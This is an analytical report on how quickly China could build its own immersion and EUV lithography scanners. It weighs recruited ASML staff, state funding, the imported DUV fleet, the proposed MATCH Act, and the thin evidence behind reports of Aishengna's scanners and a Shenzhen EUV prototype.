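In the AI Futures Project's more cautious comparison with ASML's machines, China in 2025 was 11 years, at ASML's pace, from commercial 7 nm production with its own immersion scanners. It would have to move 2.2 times as fast as ASML did to get there by 2030, and 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast to produce commercial 5 nm chips with EUV by then. Optimists have several reasons to expect China to move faster than ASML did, some much better supported by evidence than others.

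ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. Decades of published research describe what else failed. Any estimate of how many years this saves is conjecture, and AI Futures Project cautions that knowing the right approach does not necessarily make the engineering easier. According to Asia Times, two Chinese groups working on EUV light have departed from ASML's approach by vaporising the tin with solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide lasers. A Chinese columnist quoted there sensibly notes that China has a strong solid-state laser industry and that the choice avoids some patents. But these teams cannot rely on ASML's experience with carbon dioxide lasers.

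**Recruited staff.** The evidence is better here. People in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. SMIC had earlier become a serious chipmaker after Liang Mong Song arrived from TSMC and Samsung with a group of engineers. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, with about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined.

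Lin Nan, one recruit whose results are public, worked at ASML's research arm from 2015 to 2021 and then moved to a state laboratory in Shanghai. His team reported turning 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light. Asia Times compares this with 3.2 percent in a similar Dutch experiment in 2019 and a commercial standard of 5.5 percent.

Sceptics reply that much of the knowledge lies with ASML's suppliers. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them, all so specialised that nobody could train replacements quickly. China's leading optics institute, in Changchun, is still several steps behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency, according to a source cited in TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Hiring from ASML helps China more with assembling a machine than with making the parts that ASML buys.

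**Stolen secrets.** ASML disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had misappropriated data about its technology. It said its initial findings suggested that the theft was not material to its business, though it had an interest in reassuring shareholders. ASML did not name the person, and Asia Times found no evidence that it was Lin. AI Futures Project says that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and expects ASML to be outmatched if the Chinese state makes a determined effort. Although the theft is well documented, there is little evidence of how much it has helped China, and AI Futures Project gives no example of a stolen design that sped up Chinese work.

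The Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines and parts that intermediaries bought from ASML's suppliers while hiding the real customer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them, and get bonuses when they succeed. China can study its DUV scanners in the same way, and it imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024.

Bought parts could save considerable time by letting one team test a whole machine while others are still learning to make the pieces. A few salvaged mirrors may be enough for a prototype, but a fleet of scanners needs a factory that makes mirrors. Supply is already a problem for the new domestic immersion scanners. ChinaTechNews reports that some critical parts still come from Japan and that late deliveries from suppliers have limited output this year.

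### Money and customers

A shortage of money is unlikely to stop China from developing its own tools. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they would invest in EUV, and for years nobody could promise them one, but Chinese suppliers can rely on the state. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's national chip investment fund, has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. The fund also has to cover the rest of the chip industry, but ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to RAND's background notes to its EUV question.

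However, the state has funded this work before. SMEE took on a state contract in 2002 to build a 193 nm dry scanner but fell well short, and a second state programme followed in 2008. According to Asia Times, inefficiency and corruption weakened parts of the national effort. The Daily Perspective's *China's chip push reveals uncomfortable truth* (2026) reports that Chinese chip executives called the country's lithography sector "small, fragmented, weak".

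State funding also encourages early announcements. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity for a prototype can attract more funds. This is a reason to discount the dates that start-ups like Langdao Silex give for their products.

Customers may matter more to Chinese toolmakers than money. ASML at first sold tens of EUV machines a year, mainly for making smartphone chips. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese firms could see demand for more than 100 a year because of AI. Other Chinese toolmakers have already benefited from captive customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Naura, which makes etch and deposition machines, had more than four times as much revenue in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020, and has now started work on lithography.

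But AI demand helps a Chinese scanner maker only if the fabs cannot buy from ASML. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts think ASML's dominance is safe unless the United States steps in. The MATCH Act, a bill that a House committee approved in April 2026, would cut off ASML sales and servicing to SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, Huawei and YMTC. The first three are due to receive the first domestic immersion scanners. The law could shut down some Chinese production in the short run, but it would also leave those fabs as customers for domestic toolmakers. How soon China stops needing ASML therefore depends partly on whether the bill becomes law.

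### AI in toolmaking

ASML built its machines without modern AI. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and software also controls metrology and calculates the mask patterns needed to print the right shapes on the wafer. In June 2026, AI Futures Project judged that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could already help with this work.

Evidence from materials research is thinner. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had announced AI-powered work on lithography materials in May 2026. China badly needs help with these materials, but much work remains between a laboratory announcement and a photoresist that a fab will buy. The larger hopes, such as simulations that replace test runs, automated laboratories and AI researchers that learn more from each experiment, are still conjecture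 for scanners.

Sceptics reply that physical work will still set the pace, because somebody has to polish the mirror, run the light source for months and expose real wafers. Patel also says that Chinese AI companies are adding computing power much more slowly than American ones, which could leave China with weaker systems. The slower growth matters less than it sounds, because a toolmaker's engineers need only a tiny share of a country's computing power. ASML can use AI too, which protects its lead in the market, but a treaty partner needs to know when China's machines will be good enough for AI chips, even if ASML's are better.

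How much time AI could save depends on how much of the work is physical. ASML took eight years to get from its 2007 machines to a scanner capable of 7 nm. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of that time went on software, simulation and design, and that AI made this half three times as fast. The eight years would shrink to a little over five, and a Chinese scanner that started from the 2025 prototype would arrive around 2030 instead of 2033. If physical work took three quarters of the time, the same speedup would save only 16 months. Either way, a fab would still have to learn to use the machine, which took TSMC another three years.

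## The case that older imported machines matter more than domestic ones

Some analysts think the dispute over when China will match ASML distracts from the machines China already has. Chinese fabs own several hundred imported DUV scanners, and SMIC makes AI chips on them today. If these machines are China's main route to computing power, then how long they last, who repairs them and how many more China can buy matter more than when Chinese toolmakers catch up.

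The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one version of the argument in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), published two days after Reuters revealed the EUV prototype in Shenzhen. Its analysts did not expect the prototype to be commercially useful before 2030 and called China's easy access to older equipment "the real threat". They argue that computing power depends on the number of chips as well as their quality, so China can narrow the gap with many mediocre chips. These use more electricity, but China is adding power supply quickly.

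*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, quantifies the argument. Both think tanks want tighter export controls, and neither was writing about treaties.

### Counting scanners and chips

Neither group counts the whole fleet. Fedasiuk and Torres write of "several hundred" machines, which they call DUV in one place and immersion DUV in another. The 180 or so DUV scanners that China imported between 2021 and 2024 were probably all immersion machines, since ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners of all kinds in 2024 alone and China was its biggest market. Including machines bought before and since, China could plausibly have 200 to 300 immersion scanners, but that is a guess.

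Their worked estimate covers only the machines bought in 2024:

1. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners that year. Chinese buyers took 70 percent of ASML's sales, so they got about 90 machines, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.
2. A typical machine exposes at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million a year if it never stops.
3. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography passes, so the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers a year.

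Fedasiuk and Torres don't show the last division, but 90 × 2.4 million / 80 gives 2.7 million wafers, which fits. This is a theoretical ceiling, and many of these scanners went to fabs that make memory or older kinds of chip. The 70 percent is also shaky. They took it from CNAS, which applies it to immersion scanners, but a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, gives the same figure for all of ASML's DUV sales.

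Fedasiuk and Torres also say that the fleet can "almost certainly" print 1.6 million AI processor dies in 2026. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and Huawei's Ascend 910C processor contains two. The 1.6 million figure is Huawei's production target, which they took from a September 2025 Tom's Hardware article. They claim only that scanners will not stop Huawei from reaching it.

A rough check supports them. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 20 percent of them work, the low yield that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5 nm process, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers. At 80 passes each, those wafers would take 10.7 million passes, which nine immersion scanners could handle at half their theoretical speed. China bought about ten times that many scanners in 2024.

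If nine scanners are enough, something other than the number of scanners limits China's AI chip output. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and packaging as bottlenecks, and the House committee says CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, had not yet mass-produced the high-bandwidth kind. A ban on new scanner sales would therefore do little to reduce AI chip output for several years, unless the existing machines also stopped working. But the same arithmetic weakens the claim that domestic scanners hardly matter, because a few dozen good ones could support a large AI chip programme.

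The imported fleet also became the main source of China's own AI chips only recently. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025, but Fedasiuk and Torres say most of them used dies made by TSMC. According to the House committee, TSMC made nearly three million such dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. US officials estimated that Huawei itself could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. As the stockpile of TSMC dies runs out, Huawei has to rely on SMIC's scanners.

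### Why a fleet changes the timetable

The forecasts of 2030 or the mid-2030s for Chinese immersion lithography are for when China could build new 7 nm capacity with its own scanners. A country with a working fleet of immersion scanners can make 7 nm chips before it can build its own. It needs to keep its machines running and replace the ones that wear out, which is a much smaller job than equipping an industry from nothing.

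The number of new machines China needs each year depends on how long its machines last. CNAS says ASML's servicing could extend a scanner's life to 30 years, in which case China would need about seven new machines a year to maintain a fleet of 200. If machines lasted only ten years without ASML's help, it would need 20 a year, which is also the number of domestic immersion scanners planned for 2027.

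Not every replacement has to be as good as the original. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that about a dozen layers of a 7 nm chip are the most critical, and a fab needs its most accurate scanners only for those. A Chinese scanner suited to 28 nm work could handle easier layers, leaving the ASML machines for the hard ones. So China could still be making 7 nm chips in the late 2030s even if the sceptics are right about its own scanners.

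The imported machines help less at smaller nodes. SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, who put China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. The machines could let China make many more 7 nm chips, but not the chips that Nvidia sells to everyone else.

### Dependence on foreign engineers and parts

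ASML still services many of its machines in China, despite US pressure on the Dutch government to stop it. CNAS says that these scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, that only ASML can provide it, and that a cutoff would significantly degrade the fleet within a year.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a cutoff, gives a slower estimate, saying that ending service could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years". There is little evidence for either estimate. The six-month interval comes from one expert whom CNAS consulted, and Fedasiuk and Torres cite CNAS for it, so the two think tanks are not independent sources.

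There is also some evidence that Chinese fabs can manage at least partly without ASML. The Financial Times reported that they were upgrading older ASML machines with parts bought on the secondary market and fitted by third-party engineers. According to the House committee, the upgrades improved the machines enough to sustain 7 nm production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes the upgrades as preparation for a servicing ban.

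Fitting a better part is easier than keeping hundreds of machines within tolerance for ten years, and the secondary market still depends on foreign parts. Cutting off those parts would probably reduce output without ending it, because fabs could strip some scanners to repair others. Nine machines may be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target, so fabs could lose most of their scanners before AI chips ran short, as long as Beijing gave those chips priority. Output of the phone, car and memory chips made on the same kind of machine would fall first.

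### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would impose a cutoff. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate in April 2026. Existing controls bar China from buying the most advanced immersion scanners but restrict less advanced ones only for listed companies, so unlisted Chinese fabs can buy them freely. The bill would extend the ban on immersion scanners to the whole country and restrict five named Chinese chip firms by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold.

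Since ASML is Dutch, the bill gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refuse, the United States would use its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over foreign goods made with American technology. The rule could cover ASML's scanners because their light sources come from Cymer, in California.

Reuters reported that the bill's House sponsors had removed some restrictions after allies and US technology companies objected, but kept the countrywide limit on immersion scanners (*US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says a stronger version is in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence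 bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

As of 7 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Congress was due to vote on it later that month, while Republicans still controlled both houses (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby against it in Washington. The Dutch prime minister had called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*).

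The Dutch have a lot of money at stake. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent in the week before Sjoerdsma's trip. Even if the bill passes, the Dutch could delay its effect on servicing by refusing to cooperate.

### Whether a cutoff would speed up Chinese toolmaking

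ASML calls the bill a terrible idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Dutch members of parliament sent Congress a similar warning. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales this year, so the company would oppose the bill even if it didn't expect Chinese toolmaking to benefit.

Some evidence still supports the argument. Domestic machines rose from about 10 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases to 35 percent in the three years to 2025, as export controls tightened. In lithography, where ASML kept selling to China, the domestic share was only 18 percent, mostly for older or less demanding work. This is consistent with fabs buying Chinese machines only when they have to. But lithography scanners are also the hardest chipmaking machines to build, and Beijing has used targets and quotas to push fabs to buy domestic machines,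 so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the controls.

CNAS replies that "that ship has sailed", because Beijing's goal is older than the controls. Few people dispute that, but the objection is about the fabs. They avoided SMEE's scanners for years because ASML's were better, and a ban would change their choices even if it didn't change Beijing's plans.

CNAS argues more convincingly that China has a limited number of people who understand high-end lithography, and that without ASML's service some of them would have to repair old machines instead of designing new ones. But they could also learn how ASML's scanners work by repairing them. Cutting off service would most likely reduce China's chip output in the first few years and let Chinese scanners replace ASML's sooner, though nobody has good evidence on the size of either effect.

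Fedasiuk and Torres inadvertently show how the two problems are connected. They want controls based on measurable features such as overlay and lens aperture, because buyers can use a machine sold for making older chips to make advanced ones. Their example is a 28 nm scanner that SMIC was testing for 7 nm work, but the article they cite is about a Chinese scanner made by Yuliangsheng, which a ban on ASML sales could not have kept out of SMIC's fab.

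### Whether imported machines are easier to verify

For verifying a treaty, as opposed to slowing China down, the imported fleet is the easier problem. ASML has records of its sales, and anyone can estimate China's 2024 purchases from its annual report. Outsiders know much less about domestic scanners. The figure of about five for 2026 comes from press reports that neither the maker nor its customers have confirmed.

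A count of machines does not show where they are now or what they make. According to a letter from members of Congress that the House committee cites, US officials need Chinese permission for each visit to check on exported equipment, arranging a visit can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort the visitors. Third-party upgrades can make a machine more capable than the seller's records suggest. Fabs also change what they make. Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker that US controls did not single out, is preparing a 7 nm line, according to a Reuters report that the committee cites.

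Even a perfect count of the scanners would set only a loose upper limit on how many AI chips China could make, since those bought in 2024 alone could in theory print about 20 times as many wafers as Huawei's target requires. A verifier would also need to know which fabs run 7 nm processes and how many wafers they start. ASML's engineers, who visit the machines regularly, are among the few outsiders who could notice this, and the MATCH Act would end their visits.

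## How far Chinese immersion lithography has come

Public information about immersion scanners built in China comes from a few company filings, one government contract and a series of news stories with anonymous sources. Much of the dispute between sceptics and optimists is about how far to trust those stories.

### SMEE

SMEE has worked on DUV scanners since 2002, but it has had lasting success only with older, simpler i-line machines. These use 365 nm ultraviolet light and mostly go to plants that package finished chips, where the patterns are much coarser. According to AI Futures Project, SMEE also sold a 248 nm scanner in the early 2010s, which brought in about $50 million before the firm dropped it for lack of interest.

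Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, reports that industry sources he trusts rate SMEE's packaging machines at least as highly as those of the American firm Veeco, the market leader. In 2025 SMEE spun this business off as a separate company, AMIES, which claims to have 500 machines in use. SMEE kept the work of building scanners to print the transistors themselves, a product that had not sold.

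Official documents suggest that the machines SMEE can sell are still far from immersion. In December 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology ordered a scanner from the firm for about 110 million yuan ($16 million). According to Tom's Hardware, the contract specifies a 248 nm machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. The "800" in its model number had set off rumours that it was the SSA800, the 28 nm immersion scanner that an SMEE shareholder announced and then retracted in 2023. The industry ministry presented two Chinese scanners in 2024, and Asia Times compared the better one with machines that Nikon announced 20 years earlier.

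None of this rules out a prototype. Raaijmakers thinks SMEE may have delivered working SSA800s to SMIC and research institutes after 2023, although the model is missing from the product list on SMEE's website. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that no fab has ever deployed one.

### Yuliangsheng

The machine that changed the discussion came from Yuliangsheng, a much younger firm founded in Shanghai in 2022 with registered capital of one billion yuan (about $149 million). Its parent is SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei spun out in 2021 after losing access to TSMC. Both firms reportedly employ former Huawei engineers and get money from the Shenzhen government and other state bodies. AI Futures Project warns that their ownership and projects are unclear, perhaps because export controls give Huawei a reason to work through obscure subsidiaries.

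In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion scanner. Its sources said Yuliangsheng had already shipped some pre-commercial machines and hoped to start mass production as early as 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that three test machines were in fabs by late 2025, but adds that nobody has officially confirmed this number.

Even the project's name is uncertain. Tom's Hardware says the immersion scanner is codenamed "Mount Everest", but AI Futures Project, citing the Financial Times, links that name to SiCarrier's work on EUV. Outsiders who cannot tell the two projects apart may credit one with the other's progress.

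Still, the SMIC test is stronger evidence than anything in SMEE's record. SMIC runs China's most advanced chip production, and its engineers know what a good scanner does because they use ASML's every day.

### Aishengna and the July 2026 reports

On 27 July 2026 The Information, a US technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The first scanners were to go to SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML's shares fell by more than 8 percent at one point that day.

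Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of seven billion yuan, about a billion dollars. Its two shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, are state-owned. It has no website and has published nothing about its work. Reuters' single source said that Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that the machine needs further testing and is far from matching ASML's models.

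If Reuters' source is right about the merger, Aishengna is mostly a new owner for Yuliangsheng's scanner, which SMIC had been testing for ten months. Raaijmakers doubts that a complete unknown could suddenly produce an immersion scanner fit for production, but he judges the newcomer by SMEE's record and does not discuss Yuliangsheng. His objection would be a good one if the firm had started from nothing in 2023.

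News outlets also disagree about whether Aishengna has delivered anything. Reuters, repeating The Information, wrote that the company was expected to deliver the machines during 2026. Three days after the first story, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. A few hours later, *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026), from the same Taiwanese outlet, described the company only as "reportedly coordinating limited production".

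The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. It would mean that Aishengna had finished its entire 2026 output by July, even though late parts from Japan were reportedly slowing it down that year. DIGITIMES may have counted the test machines that Yuliangsheng had already placed with fabs. Shortly afterwards, Tom's Hardware still reported that the first machines were due later in the year for checks on production lines, with volume output to follow.

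| Claim | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Aishengna exists, with seven billion yuan of capital and two state shareholders | Company records |
| It shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng | Company and recruitment records |
| SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since 2025 | Anonymous sources, Financial Times |
| Aishengna leads production and has absorbed the Yuliangsheng and SMEE teams | One anonymous source, Reuters |
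| About five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | Anonymous sources, The Information |
| Deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT expected in 2026 | Two anonymous people, The Information |
| The first five scanners already delivered by 30 July | DIGITIMES alone |

The company records make the story more believable, since a firm with a billion dollars and Yuliangsheng's address is presumably involved with scanners, but they don't show that it has built any. Reuters' source may be one of the people who spoke to The Information, in which case the two reports are not independent. Aishengna, its shareholders and all three customers did not respond to Reuters. China's state press did not confirm the news. China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) covered the fall in American shares and attributed the claim of production to "a report".

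ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography firms had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). These firms may well lack motivation while their customers can still buy from ASML, which fits ASML's warning that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking. ASML knows more about Chinese fabs than almost anyone, but Fouquet gave no figures, so his remark does not settle how far the firms have come.

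### From 28 nm to 7 nm

The day after the first report, JP Morgan analysts objected that a handful of scanners is not high-volume manufacturing. They wrote that what matters there is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Nobody has published figures for any of these for the Chinese machine.

The reports do give a node, but it is less informative than it looks. The machine reportedly prints "28 nm-class" features in one exposure and reaches 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, by multipatterning. "28 nm-class" means that one exposure is enough for the finest layers of a 28 nm chip, whose lines are wider than 28 nm. No immersion scanner can print lines narrower than about 36 nm in one exposure. The reports give no overlay figure with the 7 nm claim, so it is evidence about the lenses but not about whether a fab could use the machine to make 7 nm chips.

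Multipatterning leaves little room for overlay errors. An error of 15 nm, the figure in SMEE's government contract, would nearly close every second gap on a 7 nm chip with lines and gaps of 20 nm, so SMEE's saleable product is far from accurate enough. Building fine lines from deposited walls tolerates larger errors, because the film sets the spacing, but the fab still needs accurate overlay to cut those lines in the right places.

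Toolmakers have taken decades to reduce overlay error. Nikon's first DUV machine, from 1988, eventually achieved 100 nm, and ASML's NXT:2100i of 2022 achieves 1.5 nm, according to SemiAnalysis. For ASML's newest immersion scanner, the NXT:2150i, the business blog i-SCOOP gives less than 1 nm, while Tom's Hardware gives 2.5 nm for ASML's current flagships. The two sources may be using different measures, since toolmakers quote one figure for layers printed on the same scanner and a higher one for layers printed on different machines.

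The second figure matters more for China because a Chinese scanner would have to print layers on top of ones printed by ASML machines. @lithos_graphein puts the number of ASML immersion scanners in China at about 350, more than the import figures suggest. Raaijmakers says this kind of matching takes years of calibration, process control and software work, and gives it as one reason for Nikon's tiny market share. The need for matching also complicates the idea of using Chinese scanners for the easy layers and ASML's for the hard ones, because easy layers tolerate larger errors but still have to line up.

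**Throughput.** Chinese sources almost never mention speed, according to Raaijmakers, who suspects that the Chinese scanner processes only a handful of wafers an hour. He puts the commercial minimum at about 100. *光刻机巨头CEO，发声* (黄, 2026) reports that ASML intends the immersion scanners it delivers in 2027 to reach 330. Raaijmakers's estimate is an inference, not a measurement, but he has a physical reason for it. As the wafer moves faster under the lens, accuracy gets worse, bubbles form in the water, and the wafer drags out small trails of droplets. A machine can therefore have good overlay at low speed and lose it at working speed, so an overlay figure reported without a speed would also be of limited use.

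A slow scanner is also slower to improve, because engineers learn what is wrong with a scanner by looking at finished wafers, and a slow one produces far fewer. Suppose a fab sends a batch of 25 wafers through 80 passes on one machine. At five wafers an hour, the exposures alone take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. At 100 wafers an hour they take 20 hours, and at 300 they take less than seven.

The first wafers that research institutes exposed on ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects each, largely because of bubbles, and ASML needed years to fix the problem. One of its remedies was a curtain of carbon dioxide gas that holds the water in place. ASML patented many of its solutions, and Chinese engineers can read the patents. Raaijmakers thinks the patents may have steered them towards alternatives, because a scanner that copied the patented designs could not be sold abroad.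 That restriction hardly matters for scanners that stay in China.

ANI's *China's Homegrown DUV Litho Tool Shakes Up Global Chip Race* (2026), citing the Korea Herald, reports that Korean experts expect two to three years of testing, with yields of 10 to 20 percent at first, compared with the 90 percent needed for profitable mass production. If losses are spread evenly over the passes, raising yield from 15 to 90 percent means cutting the loss at each pass by a factor of 18. For a chip that needs 80 passes, the loss at each pass would have to fall from one chip in 43 to one in 760. Other machines also spoil chips, so some of the improvement could come from them. The experts don't specify a node, and their estimate is presumably a judgement based on experience with other new tools.

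**Uptime.** Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the South China Morning Post that delivering a machine is not the same as qualifying it for continuous production. Liu reports that he called it very difficult to make an immersion scanner that is commercially viable and runs around the clock for a year. Only production machines have to meet that standard. A wafer spends more than three months in the fab, so a fault in an early layer may take about that long to show up. Two to three years of testing leaves time for eight to twelve full rounds of processing in sequence, although a fab can run many batches at once.

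### Whether the news refutes the mid-2030s forecast

Some readers thought the July reports contradicted the June forecast from AI Futures Project. ChinaTechNews compared the two under a headline about analysts who had written off China's chipmaking ambitions. Tom's Hardware erred in the other direction, with a headline that gave 2038 as the date for China's first viable 7 nm-capable scanner. In the forecast, 2038 is the latest date in one of two ranges, and it refers to large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips.

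The forecast already allowed for most of what happened. It accepted the Financial Times report of the SMIC test and expected a Chinese production scanner in 2027. If The Information is right, production began in 2026, but with five machines for testing. Yuliangsheng's sources had promised roughly this ten months earlier, with pilot machines first and larger numbers in 2027.

How the news changes the forecast's dates depends on which ASML machine the new scanners resemble. The table below repeats the forecast's product-level method starting from 2026, again counting the years to ASML's 7 nm-capable scanner of 2015 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018.

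| If the 2026 machines match | Years to 2015 and 2018 | Chinese 7 nm date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASML's systems of 2007 | 8 and 11 | 2034 to 2037 |
| ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009 | 6 and 9 | 2032 to 2035 |
| ASML's NXT:1980Di of 2015 | 0 and 3 | 2026 to 2029 |

Raaijmakers's view that the five machines are most likely working prototypes fits the first row, which is a year later than the original forecast. AI Futures Project expected the first production model to fit the second row. The Financial Times compared the scanner that SMIC was testing in 2025 with the NXT:1950i, which would move the second row a further year earlier, to between 2031 and 2034. Only the third row would refute the forecast, and no public evidence supports it. That would require evidence of overlay and throughput close to those of the NXT:1980Di, and the Reuters source, who seems well disposed to the project, said the machine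 was far from matching ASML's.

The early end of these ranges is probably the better guide, because the later date in each row includes the three years TSMC spent working out how to make 7 nm chips with immersion. SMIC already makes them on ASML scanners. Adapting its process to a new machine would take real work, but SMIC would not have to invent the process.

The news bears more on the shorter forecasts. Output of 20 machines in 2027 would put high-volume scanner production within reach in the period UBS estimates, 2028 to 2031, and perhaps at the early end. That plan is fragile because it depends on a supply of domestic parts that does not yet exist. Beijing has supported demand by requiring fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic firms since the end of 2025. However, fabs can meet that quota with etch and deposition machines, so it doesn't guarantee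 that any of them will use a Chinese scanner on an important layer. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for wafers from an Aishengna machine with published throughput and yield, and for deliveries close to 20 in 2027.

A treaty partner may also care about when China could make AI chips with domestic scanners at a loss, which could be earlier than the date AI Futures Project forecast. The project's milestone requires large-scale commercial use, and the 90 percent yield that the Korean experts mention is a condition for profit. SMIC already makes phone processors for Huawei on its 5 nm-class process, with yields that outsiders estimate at about 20 percent. A government willing to pay for such low yields could also use domestic scanners to make 7 nm AI chips while most of the chips on each wafer failed, some years before production became commercially viable. None of the published forecasts gives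 a date for this kind of unprofitable production.

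## How credible the reported EUV prototype is

Both sides of the argument over China's timetable rely on Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025), which reported a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. AI Futures Project starts one of its EUV estimates from the machine, and optimists cite the target dates in the article. Almost everything public about the machine comes from this article, and most of the article comes from two anonymous sources. Other coverage, such as Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), summarises Reuters, so it doesn't count as confirmation.

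### What Reuters' sources said

According to the two people, former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's and finished it in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The team first tried to match ASML's size, failed, and then made the prototype many times larger to get more power. The two people and a third source said Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved. Huawei and the Chinese government did not respond to Reuters. ASML neither confirmed nor denied the story, and said only that copying its technology was "no small feat".

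| Claim | Who told Reuters | Outside support | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The team finished a machine in early 2025, and it generates EUV light | Two people | None for the machine itself | An inspection that found only separate components |
| It has not made working chips | The same two people | Nobody has shown such a chip | A Chinese EUV-made chip from before December 2025 |
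| Former ASML engineers made it possible | The same two people | Recruitment offers, patents, policy documents | Staff records without ASML veterans |
| It contains parts from older ASML machines | The same two people | Auction listings, and German lenses in a Chinese DUV scanner | A parts list, or an audit that accounts for ASML's old machines |
| It contains restricted parts from Nikon and Canon | One of the two, and another source | None; Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports | A parts list |
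| An optics institute in Changchun got the light into the machine's optics | One person | The institute was hiring lithography researchers | Evidence that the light never left the source |
| Beijing wants working chips by 2028, and insiders think 2030 more realistic | The two people, and others close to the project | None | For the forecast, no chip by the end of 2030 |

The recruitment claim has the best support, though the evidence doesn't show that the recruits succeeded. Two current ASML employees of Chinese nationality told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had approached them since at least 2020. Government documents promised chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). One person described a veteran ASML engineer who received an identity card in a false name and then met former colleagues working under aliases. Another person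 independently confirmed the fake cards.

Reuters names one recruit, Lin Nan, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's 3.42 percent efficiency. The team fired a solid-state laser at a solid piece of tin in a vacuum chamber and measured the light that came off. A production source has to hit tens of thousands of flying tin droplets every second for months. The experiment is good evidence that Chinese researchers understand the plasma, but it isn't evidence that the Shenzhen machine exists, because the results would be the same without it.

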